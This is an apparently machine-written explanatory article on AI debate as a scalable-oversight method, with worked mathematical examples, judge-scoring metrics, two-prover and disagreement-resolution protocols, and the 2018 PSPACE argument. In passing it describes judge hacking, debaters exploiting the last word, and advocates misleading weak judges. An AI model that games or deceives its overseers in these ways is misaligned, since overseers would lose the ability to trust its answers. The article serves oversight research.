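# AI Debate as a Way to Check Hard Mathematical Answers

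## What AI debate is and why it is tested on mathematics

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not have done. Two strong models argue over whether an answer is right, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the argument and gives a verdict. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system.

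Developers train models by having people, or other models standing in for them, grade outputs, and training makes the highly graded kinds of output more frequent. This works as long as the grader can tell good from bad. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much a human grader can follow. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise when done well. In harder tasks still, the grader can read the answer and its explanation and miss the flaw. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be faulty too, so somebody has to point out the flaw in the criticism, and so on. In a debate, two models take turns making these criticisms. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that, without some such help, graders who cannot separate true from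 false will train a model merely to sound truthful.

The proposal depends on the assumption that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect debaters let a judge with little computing power settle very long chains of reasoning. They also said that experiments are needed to find out whether the assumption holds in any given setting.

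### A debate over one wrong step

In the most common form of debate in mathematics, a prover offers a solution and defends it, and a critic examines it and argues about whether it is correct. The judge reads both. The prover is also called the proposer, the generator or Alice, and the critic is sometimes called Bob. A rebuttal is any later speech that answers the other side.

Suppose the claim is that whenever 12 divides the square of a whole number n, 12 also divides n. The prover gives a short proof: 12 divides n × n, a number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, and both factors are n. The critic answers that this rule holds for prime numbers, but 12 is not prime, and n = 6 is a counterexample because 12 divides 6 × 6 = 36 but does not divide 6. The prover may reply that the rule is a textbook theorem, which is nearly true. The judge can still check the counterexample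 with simple arithmetic, without knowing the theorem.

A judge reading the proof alone might well have accepted it, because the false rule closely resembles a true one. Finding the counterexample 6 took some understanding of why the rule fails, but checking it takes almost none. If 12 is changed to 3, the proof becomes sound, and a critic who wants to reject it has no counterexample and can only complain about missing detail. One of the main things the experiments measure is whether a weak judge is persuaded by such complaints.

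The critic's role differs between studies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the critic gains exactly what the prover loses, so it is rewarded for every rejection, deserved or not. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, the critic may agree with the prover if it finds the solution right. Both designs have a judge, unlike a different technique also called debate, in which several copies of a model discuss a question and take a majority vote.

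Most of the mathematical experiments use a model as the judge because models are cheaper and faster than people, but it is doubtful that a model can stand in for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared models with 507 human participants on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068).

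### Consultancy and the judge alone

A judge's score after a debate is hard to interpret without knowing how the same judge does without one. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in which one expert argues unopposed for an answer and the judge may ask questions. A coin toss decides whether the expert must defend the right answer or a wrong one. They designed this as a worst case of training on human feedback, with a fluent adviser whom the judge has no reason to trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use has much the same structure, since a person usually asks one model a question and then decides whether to believe the answer. Comparing debate with consultancy shows the effect of adding an opponent when an expert is already arguing for an answer.

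The coin toss makes consultancy easy to beat, however, because a consultant that must defend a falsehood half the time will often mislead the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore warned in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that outperforming it is modest evidence for debate. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) describes an alternative in which the model chooses which answer to defend. This is the natural arrangement in mathematics, where the model solves the problem and then defends its answer. Comparing debate with open consultancy tests whether a critic protects the judge from mistakes the prover makes on its own.

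Papers also test the judge without any advocacy, using two baselines that are easy to confuse. In the first, the judge sees only the question and solves the problem itself. If it does as well this way as after a debate, the stronger models have not helped it. In the second, the judge also sees a proposed solution and marks it right or wrong. This is close to what developers do when they use one model to grade another. It is also the harder test of the arguments, because the judge already has the prover's work. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a web post on the same project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate beat consultancy for one pair of models tested on mathematics, but the judge did just as well as with debate when it read the solution without any arguments.

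### Two ways for debaters to be stronger

An information gap exists when the debaters have seen something the judge has not. Michael and colleagues had people judge debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In a reasoning gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at reasoning about it.

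When debaters have information the judge lacks, one may win by producing the right quotation, so the judge's improvement could come from retrieved evidence rather than better checking of arguments. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens once the judge can see the passage. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" With a proof, the judge can see the whole argument, so a judge who misses the error lacks skill, which a quotation cannot supply.

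### Helping a judge and training a model

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training method. Two copies of a model debate, the judge picks a winner, and the model is rewarded according to the verdict, much as game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves. After training, they intended users to take the model's opening answer without holding a debate. They hoped that a model that had faced a capable critic thousands of times would no longer give answers that a critic could refute.

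Training of this kind is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and shifts towards the ones that earn reward. Researchers call it reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the reward is an AI judge's verdict, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the reward comes from comparing the answer with a known one. In mathematics, RLVR gives an approximate upper limit on how well RLAIF can work, because checking against a known answer is consistent and unaffected by persuasive writing.

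Many experiments skip training and have existing models debate, then count how often the judge is right. This takes far less computation and measures whether debate helps a judge with one answer at a time. Kenton and colleagues called such results a proxy in 2024, because the theory predicts accurate verdicts only when the debaters have been fully trained through debate. The proxy can mislead in both directions. A judge that marks ordinary solutions well may do badly on solutions that training has shaped to win its approval. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing correct work is called judge hacking. On the other hand, a critic that adds little to a single verdict could still be valuable in training if it learns to expose each new trick as the prover finds it. Google DeepMind researchers argued in 2026 that debate's main benefit comes during training.

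### Why mathematics

To check whether a judge was right, an experimenter needs a source of truth other than the judge. Competition mathematics problems have known answers, which the experimenter can hide from the judge and use only for scoring. Kenton and colleagues deliberately ran their 2026 debate training this way to imitate tasks that have no answer key. Those are the tasks that need debate, since a developer who had the answers would train on them directly.

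In mathematics, researchers can also measure the gap in skill between the prover and the judge by having each model solve the problems alone. The judge in that study solved 66.7% of the validation problems, and the prover started slightly lower but soon overtook it. Such gaps are getting harder to find on familiar contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the American final-answer contests AIME and HMMT, and a debate can do little to help a judge that already solves nearly every problem. Researchers therefore need harder problems or weaker judges. Elasky and colleagues discarded several collections of problems because their models had already mastered them, and others because the supplied answers were too often wrong, which would have caused correct verdicts to be marked as errors.

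The main weakness of the test is that it checks only the final answer, which a prover can reach by faulty reasoning. Suppose the earlier example asked for the largest number certain to divide n whenever 12 divides n². A prover that halves 12 gets the right answer, 6, but the same method gives 8 when 16 divides n², and the right answer there is 4. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had former olympiad contestants and national finalists grade solutions whose final answers were correct. Only 59.5% of those from OpenAI's o3 had a correct proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, about as accurate on final answers, lost only 8% when the graders also required valid reasoning. Earlier models did much worse on harder problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual check by Mahdavi and colleagues on 455 problems shortlisted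 for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions that ended in the right answer, 12.5% of those by OpenAI's o1 and none of those by DeepSeek R1 were correct throughout.

This weakness changes the judge's job as well as the meaning of the score. Suppose a critic correctly objects that halving 12 proves nothing. If the experimenter scores verdicts by the final answer, a judge persuaded by this objection is marked wrong, because 6 is correct. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that knows the reasoning is flawed must still work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming a single bad step. Scoring by final answer therefore removes part of the advantage debate is supposed to offer. Some questions also have no agreed answer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute raised this objection to the early debate experiments in Quanta Magazine, and success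 on mathematics does not answer it.

### How to score a judge

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, overrates a judge that accepts every solution. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, that judge scores 60% without detecting any of the 40 wrong ones.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring the judge separately on right and wrong solutions. The F1 score for each group is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of solutions the judge correctly placed in the group, FP is the number it wrongly placed there, and FN is the number it wrongly left out. On the right solutions, our judge has TP = 60, FP = 40 and FN = 0, so F1 is 120/160, or 0.75. On the wrong solutions, TP = 0, so F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.375. Elasky and colleagues cite nearly the same case from their logic puzzles, where a judge that always sided with the prover would score 60.8%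 on accuracy and 0.378 on macro-F1.

Youden's J adds the share of right solutions accepted to the share of wrong solutions rejected and subtracts 1. The judge that accepts everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Any judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the solutions also expects 0, and a perfect judge gets 1. Here are three judges on the same 100 solutions:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J | Matthews correlation |
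|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60% | 0.375 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Tosses a fair coin (expected result) | 50% | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 48 of the 60 right and 12 of the 40 wrong | 76% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A judge that guesses at random scores higher on macro-F1 than one that always says yes, but lower on accuracy, even though neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Julian Michael raised this objection in the comments on the post by Elasky and colleagues. He argued that consultancy pushes judges towards agreement, so debate could score higher on macro-F1 merely because its verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues recomputed their comparisons with J, and the gains they had reported held up.

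Matthews correlation, the last column, is the ordinary correlation between the verdicts and the truth, running from −1 to 1. With right solutions as the positive class and TN for wrong solutions rejected, it equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) divided by the square root of (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN). For the judge that accepts everything, this is zero over zero, which is set to 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues tracked it through training in 2026 and treated a fall as the sign of judge hacking. Unlike J, it depends on the share of solutions that are right as well as on the judge, as Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) show in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. If the third judge in the table kept accepting 80% of right solutions and rejecting 70% of wrong ones while the prover improved from 60% right to 90%, J would stay at 0.5 but the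 Matthews correlation would fall to about 0.35. A fall is much harder to attribute to this effect when the prover's accuracy is also falling.

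## Two provers with rival solutions and critics who answer each other

A critic can show that a solution is wrong without having a better one. If the judge receives two rival solutions instead, rejecting one may still leave a usable answer. This arrangement is also closer to the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge decides which of two agents gave the more true and useful information.

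Suppose two provers are asked how many three-digit numbers contain at least one 7. Prover A subtracts the numbers with no 7 from all 900. The first digit can be anything except 0 and 7, and the other two anything except 7, so the answer is 900 − 8 × 9 × 9 = 252. Prover B counts by position: 100 numbers have 7 as the first digit, 90 as the second and 90 as the third, which makes 280. B must then correct for numbers with several 7s, which the sum counts more than once, and doing this properly also gives 252.

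### The order of events

1. Each prover receives the problem and writes a solution without seeing the other's. The experimenter may ask for different approaches. Private reasoning stays hidden from the other side and from the judge.
2. The provers exchange solutions, and a critic for each side attacks the other side's solution. In the experiments described below, the provers do this themselves.
3. Each side answers the objections to its own solution and presses those of its own objections that still stand. This can go on for several rounds.
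4. The judge reads the problem, both solutions and all the speeches, and gives a verdict.

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako had both sides speak at the same time. Neither side saw the other's speech until the round was over, so neither had the last word. When sides take turns, the last speaker can make claims that nobody answers, and critics learned to exploit this in one training experiment on the MATH problem set. Simultaneous speeches still reach the judge in some order, and the judge may favour the first or last one. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore showed the judge each debate in both orders and averaged the results.

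Older experiments assigned each debater a side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), one debater defended the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Assigning sides guarantees that exactly one debater is right, but it requires a model that can argue well for something false. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the project was dropped chiefly because the researchers could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to do this competently on easy coding questions. Elasky and Nakasako also thought it unwise to train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions, and let each prover defend whatever solution it had reached. This suits mathematics, where there is usually no list of wrong answers to assign, but it means that both provers may be right or both wrong.

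### Three scoring rules on one problem

Suppose A answers 252 and B answers 280 because it didn't correct for double counting. A's side points out that B counted 770 twice, once for each 7, and the judge can quickly confirm this.

Under separate grading, the judge marks each solution right or wrong, and each prover's reward is the mark on its own solution. A gets 1 and B gets 0. A gained nothing by exposing the double count, because B's mark does not affect A's reward. With a word limit on speeches, the attack even puts A at a disadvantage, because it leaves fewer words for defending the subtraction.

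Under winner-takes-all, the side the judge prefers gets 1 and the other gets 0, so a side can gain by attacking its rival's answer as well as by defending its own. But suppose A has also made a mistake, forgetting that a three-digit number cannot begin with 0. It subtracts 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and answers 171. B's side can object that the 729 includes strings such as 012, and A's side can still object that B counted 770 twice. Both objections are correct and the judge may well accept both, but one side will still get the full reward for a wrong answer.

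Letting the judge name one winner or reject both solutions avoids this problem. If the two answers are 171 and 280, nobody gets a reward. When the answers differ, each side still has a reason to attack the other's solution, because it cannot win while the judge prefers its rival. The table shows the rewards from a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Answers of A and B | Separate grading | Winner takes all | One winner or none |
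|---|---|---|---|
| 252 and 280 | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |
| 171 and 280 | A 0, B 0 | 1 for one of them | A 0, B 0 |
| 252 and 252 | A 1, B 1 | 1 for one of them | 1 for one of them |

Letting the judge also accept both solutions would seem fairer in the last row, but the judge would then be giving each solution its own yes-or-no mark. If the provers' rewards follow those marks, this is separate grading again, and the provers no longer have a reason to attack each other's solutions.

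### How often each case arises

Suppose each prover is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of problems, and neither is right on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Exactly one is right on the remaining 48%.

On 100 such problems, a flawless judge under winner-takes-all rewards a right solution 84 times and a wrong one 16 times. It also denies reward to 36 right solutions that faced another right one. The main attraction of having two provers is that the user gets 84 right answers, while a single prover would give only 60. The size of this gain depends on the judge. If the judge picks correctly in a fraction p of the 48 problems where only one solution is right, the chosen answer is right 36 + 48p times. A judge that tosses a coin scores 60, the same as one prover with no debate.

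These numbers also show that the complaint about separate grading does not apply to every judge. If two wrong provers never give the same wrong answer, the answers differ in 64 problems, and A is right in 24 of them, or 37.5%. Once the judge knows that B is wrong, 40 problems remain possible, and A is right in 24 of those, or 60%. A would therefore have a good reason to refute B if the judge drew this inference, even while marking the solutions separately, but not if the judge marked each solution strictly on its own merits.

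Assuming that the provers fail independently is generous, because two copies of one model tend to find the same problems hard. Suppose that each prover is still right 60% of the time, but both fail together on 28 problems out of 100 instead of 16. Then both succeed on 48, only 24 are contested, and the most a perfect judge can achieve falls from 84 to 72. Elasky and Nakasako's results suggest that such overlap is large. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, two provers from the GPT-5 family were both right in 44% of rounds. Elsewhere they report that the debaters were right in 44–48% of rounds. If that figure refers to each debater separately, independent provers would both have been right in at most 23% of rounds, compared with the 44% observed.

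### When two approaches reach the same answer

If both provers answer 252, the judge must still decide whether 252 is right. Agreement is good evidence only if wrong provers would usually have disagreed. Let s be the chance that two wrong provers give the same wrong answer. In the 60% example, an agreed answer is right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16s). That is about 96% if s is 0.1, but only 69% if wrong provers always make the same mistake.

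This is why the provers are asked for different approaches, since mistakes that spoil a subtraction rarely spoil a count by position. But different methods do not protect against a shared misreading of the question. If both provers treat 007 and 070 as three-digit numbers, A gets 1,000 − 729 = 271 and B, with its correction done properly, gets 300 − 30 + 1 = 271. Both answers are wrong even though neither calculation contains an error. When the answers agree, the judge should look hardest at what the two solutions have in common, beginning with how they read the question.

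Agreement between the provers on an answer helps less if the judge has to assess their proofs. A sound argument for 252 doesn't make an unsound argument for the same number valid, so the judge has to check both. An experimenter could forbid the second prover from repeating the first one's answer, but that would force the second prover to defend something it believes is false whenever the first is right. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a post about debates over images, argues for letting both debaters propose the same answer.

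When the answers differ, comparing the solutions can save the judge work. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes a system that finds where rival solutions diverge and compares only the branches there. Choosing between two next steps is often easier than reconstructing the whole solution. This works best when the solutions share an approach and one of them makes an error partway through. A's subtraction and B's count differ from the first line, so A's side could move the dispute to a smaller case instead. For two-digit numbers, B's uncorrected method gives 10 + 9 = 19, but the judge can list the numbers with a 7 and find 18. Asking for different approaches makes shared errors less likely but makes the solutions harder to compare line by line.

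### The trial that Elasky and Nakasako abandoned

Elasky and Nakasako tested debate between two provers on coding tasks and ARC-AGI puzzles, not on mathematics. The weaker GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The provers wrote their solutions, then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. For comparison, the judge also saw pairs of solutions defended by two consultants who did not interact, and pairs with no speeches.

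Debate did worse than consultancy in six of the eight comparisons with two provers, and was not significantly different in the other two. It did worse because the judge accepted wrong solutions. On the coding tasks, the GPT-5 judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the solutions, 39% after hearing two consultants and 90% after a debate. When both provers were wrong, its verdict was correct in 11% of debates, compared with 62% of consultancies.

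Debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts on the bare solutions, while two consultants changed 4.6%, and 76% of the changes after debate were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They also report preliminary signs of a bias towards accepting both. Although two different programs can both be correct, 252 and 280 cannot both be the answer to a mathematical problem, so a judge of mathematics has a simple reason not to accept both. It could still wrongly assume that one of them must be right.

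The GPT-5 provers were both right in 82% of the coding rounds, so the both-wrong figures come from a minority of rounds. They still show that adding an option to reject both answers is not enough. In the 60% example, a judge that correctly rejected both answers only 11% of the time would accept a wrong answer in about 14 of the 16 problems that neither prover had solved.

In their later web post, Elasky and colleagues give a different reason for dropping the format. They say they realised that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge grades each only on the quality of its final answer. This objection applies mainly to training. The trial did not train the models, so incentives could act only through the instructions and through a variant in which each debater wrote four speeches and used the highest-scoring one. With two provers, that variant made no significant difference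 to the gap between debate and consultancy. Requiring the judge to name one winner or none would restore the incentive, but it would not make a reluctant judge more willing to reject both solutions.

As a by-product, the debates often exposed faulty tests or ambiguous instructions in the coding tasks, which led to a repaired version of the benchmark. Of the 1,140 original tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. Debate might be similarly useful to a mathematician with a badly worded problem.

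### Compared with one prover and one critic

With one prover and one critic, the judge has a single question to answer, and every speech is relevant to it. The critic does not have to solve the problem. It can refute the answer 280 by pointing to 770, without knowing that the correct answer is 252. A wrong solution can also lose when neither model has a right one, so the judge needs no special verdict for problems that both models would get wrong.

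Giving the critic a reason to engage is also easy. Kenton and colleagues reward every rejection, which also encourages attacks on correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues propose a milder scheme for future training. When prover and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything. A critic then has no motive to invent objections to a solution it believes, and it loses if it accepts a wrong one. *Trust but Verify* (2026) keeps the second model purely sceptical but lets it judge an argument sufficient, incomplete or wrong, so it can object to missing detail without claiming that the answer is false.

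With a single prover, the judge has no alternative when it rejects an answer. If the prover is right 60% of the time, a perfect judge rejects 40 answers in 100. A second prover would have solved 24 of those 40 problems if its errors were independent of the first's. In practice, a developer could get much of the same benefit by asking the prover to try again after a rejection, and the judge would still examine only one solution at a time. A second advocate does not replace the critic, however. On coding tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that giving the judge a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate for the stronger Qwen models, the pair for which a critic had helped.

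### Discussion that ends in a vote

Much of the research on "multi-agent debate" concerns the other technique called debate, which ends in a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues trace it to work by Yilun Du and colleagues in 2023, in which models read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, without having to defend a position. The technique aims to make the group more accurate than a single member, which does not help a supervisor who cannot follow the group's reasoning.

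In *When Debate Helps* (2026), each model receives its peers' answers, writes a short note on the agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness, and then gives its final answer. A judge reads the candidate solutions only when the vote is tied.

Voting works if errors are independent. Three independent solvers who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 64.8% of the time, but if all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60%. Discussion can make this worse by spreading one model's errors to the others. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall over successive rounds even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers to agree with the others.

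Any gain from discussion may also come from the extra computation. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this with identical models over three rounds, using school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers and a set of university-level questions. One control replaced the peers' messages with noise. In another, each model revised its own work alone, and this did better than discussion. A judged debate needs a similar control, since a judge might also improve just by reading the solution several times.

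*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* replaces the majority vote with a judge. It trains the judge on cases where the majority was wrong, with a penalty for choosing the popular wrong answer and a reward for choosing the correct minority one.

### Five agents checking one answer: AEGIS-D

AEGIS-D, a system for checking solutions to competition problems, also uses a group of models but asks them to examine a candidate answer instead of producing their own. Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, built it to clean mathematical data, where a fluent but subtly wrong solution can go unnoticed. Five agents with different roles first analyse the candidate independently, without seeing the known answer. They then exchange structured arguments for up to five rounds. Even if no agent has refuted the candidate, the system accepts it only if they have found positive evidence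 that it is right.

The test set contained 195 variants of 58 problems at the level of the International and US Mathematical Olympiads and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The variants were chosen to be hard to verify. A single judge reached a precision of 55.1%, so just over half of the answers it accepted were right. AEGIS-D reached 92.5% and accepted 8.3 times fewer wrong answers. If both systems faced the same variants, these figures imply that AEGIS-D also accepted about a fifth more right answers than the single judge, so its higher precision did not come merely from rejecting more answers.

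Some of the improvement came simply from repeated checking, since five agents talking for five rounds do far more work than one judge. Sun and colleagues switched the main components on and off separately and found that the rule demanding positive evidence and the differences between the agents' roles accounted for most of the remaining reduction in false acceptances. The evidence rule targets the mistake GPT-5-nano seemed to make in the two-prover trial, which was to trust a solution because its author had an answer to every objection.

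AEGIS-D's problem-level accuracy was only 59.8%. That is tolerable for filtering training data, where discarding a good solution does little harm, but poor for someone who needs a verdict on every answer. The experiment also did not test strong debaters with a weaker judge. It supports debate as a way for capable models to check an answer together, which is easier than enabling a less capable supervisor to check them.

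### Settling the disagreement before the judge decides

In Disagreement Resolution, a protocol from Jiang and colleagues, two provers start with different answers but do not compete. Each prover reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when the provers agree or after five turns. The judge then reads their final positions and can confirm a shared answer or override it. The protocol aims to reduce a long dispute to the one premise or step on which the two answers depend.

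The case for this protocol is easiest to see in a formula. Let q be the judge's chance of choosing the right answer when the models still disagree. Ignoring rare cases in which the judge departs from both models, its accuracy is

P(models agree on the right answer) + q × P(models still disagree).

In an ordinary debate neither side may change its answer, so the models always end in disagreement and accuracy equals q, the chance that the judge picks the right answer when they disagree. For a judge with no ability, q is ½. Such a judge does better by letting the models change their answers if they usually settle on the truth.

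The experiment used 620 multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which cover many expert subjects, not just mathematics. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
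|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, question only | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. A supervisor who always trusted the better model would have scored slightly higher overall than Disagreement Resolution, although this requires knowing which model is better.

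The models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The protocol's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the models, and on more than a third of the questions they agreed on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. With GPT-4o and Claude as the debating pair, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher on average with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3 points higher with debate.

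A proof also shows that both models end on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the calibration error. This error is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if its answer was right and 0 if wrong. The bound is above zero only if β is below 0.125. Averaged over the moves that Jiang and colleagues tabulate, the four models have errors of roughly 0.24 to 0.27, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing for them. The models were reasonably calibrated when they kept or adopted a right answer, but far too confident when they kept or adopted a wrong one.

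In one of the published transcripts, the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to identify an intermediate result. Claude found (3 + 3/7) × 7 and chose 3/7. GPT-4o chose 6, from 3 + 3, based on 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out one of the sevens. In the debate, Claude kept pointing out that its opponent had used only three numbers, and the judge chose correctly. In Disagreement Resolution, the models persuaded each other and swapped answers, then swapped back on the next turn. On the third turn, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again and Claude kept that answer, so they agreed. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn while Claude changed, they would have agreed on 6, the exchange would have stopped, and the judge would probably have accepted 6.

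Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and concede that the protocol is as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest model. They did not train any models with it. If training rewarded answers the judge accepted, and the judge accepted nearly everything the models agreed on, two models could earn reward just by agreeing. Jiang and colleagues also excluded every question on which both models began with a wrong answer (the 16% in the earlier example), where agreement would falsely reassure the judge.

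## The 2018 proof that debate lets a weak judge check long reasoning

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that two perfect debaters can lead a judge to the right answer about a calculation far too long for the judge to follow. Their method narrows the dispute until one small step remains. One of their examples is counting primes.

### Halving the dispute

Suppose the question is how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,048,576 are prime. A direct calculation takes 1,048,576 steps, each of which tests one number and adds 1 to the count if it is prime. Alice mistakes 1,000,001 for a prime, so she answers 82,026 instead of the correct 82,025. Bob disputes her answer, and the judge has no time to repeat the calculation.

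Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims 43,390 primes up to 524,288 and 38,636 above it. Bob has also done the calculation and knows the lower count is right, so he points to the upper half. Alice then divides the 38,636 between the two halves of that range, and Bob points again. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, twenty exchanges leave a single number, 1,000,001, which Alice claims is prime. Bob replies that 101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001, so the judge has only had to check twenty additions and one multiplication.

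Alice cannot hide a wrong total by dividing it differently. Her two counts must add up to that total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob can point to it. If her total were right, she could give the true counts at every step, and the debate would end at a number she had classified correctly, wherever Bob pointed.

The method also works for calculations that do not count anything. Alice then gives the complete state of the calculation at its midpoint, which is everything needed to continue from there, and Bob says which half contains an error. The judge reads twenty states and checks one step, so each state has to be short. The steps also can't involve chance. Irving and colleagues point out that if each step involves a random event, Alice can pick outcomes that are individually plausible but together lead to a result that has almost no chance of happening, and Bob can't point to any one step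 as wrong.

Doubling the length of a calculation adds only one exchange to the debate, so the judge could settle a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps in 1,000 exchanges if the debaters knew what to say.

### From alternating moves to PSPACE

In complexity theory, a method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. In the theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time method H that reads the question q and the debate, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.

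Suppose q is the question of whether a map has a route through all its towns shorter than 1,000 km. Finding such a route may take an enormous search, but once Alice shows one, the judge only has to add up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a proof that a polynomial-time judge can check. In symbols, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x) = 1, where ∃ means "there exists".

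Now suppose the question is whether some shortest route uses a particular bridge. Alice can show a route that uses it, but the judge cannot tell whether a shorter one exists. Bob can settle this by trying to produce one. The question has the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀ means "for all": there is a route x over the bridge such that every route y is at least as long. Longer debates correspond to longer chains:

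∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = 1

Alice chooses the x's that follow ∃ and wants H to output 1. Bob chooses the others and wants H to output 0. If the statement is true, Alice can always choose a move that keeps it true however Bob replies. If it is false, Bob can answer each of Alice's moves with one that keeps it false. So if both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the statement is true. The judge applies H only to the moves actually made, although the truth depends on every possible debate.

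PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and complexity theorists believe that it also contains much harder problems, such as working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can get the right answer from a perfectly played debate of polynomial length.

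Halving explains why. If s bits describe the computer's complete state, it has at most 2ˢ states. If it ever returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so a calculation that finishes takes fewer than 2ˢ steps. About s halvings therefore reduce it to a single step. Each halving is also a pair of moves in the chain above: there exists a midpoint state, chosen by Alice, such that the calculation is correct in both halves, whichever one Bob chooses. Irving and colleagues could prove their theorem in two sentences because textbooks already show that every PSPACE problem can take this form.

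Debate under these rules cannot go beyond PSPACE, since a computer could search through all possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory. The theorem also has limited relevance to ordinary proofs, because a judge can already check a fully written proof in time proportional to its length. But the proof may be far too long to read, a problem that later work addresses directly.

### The image experiment

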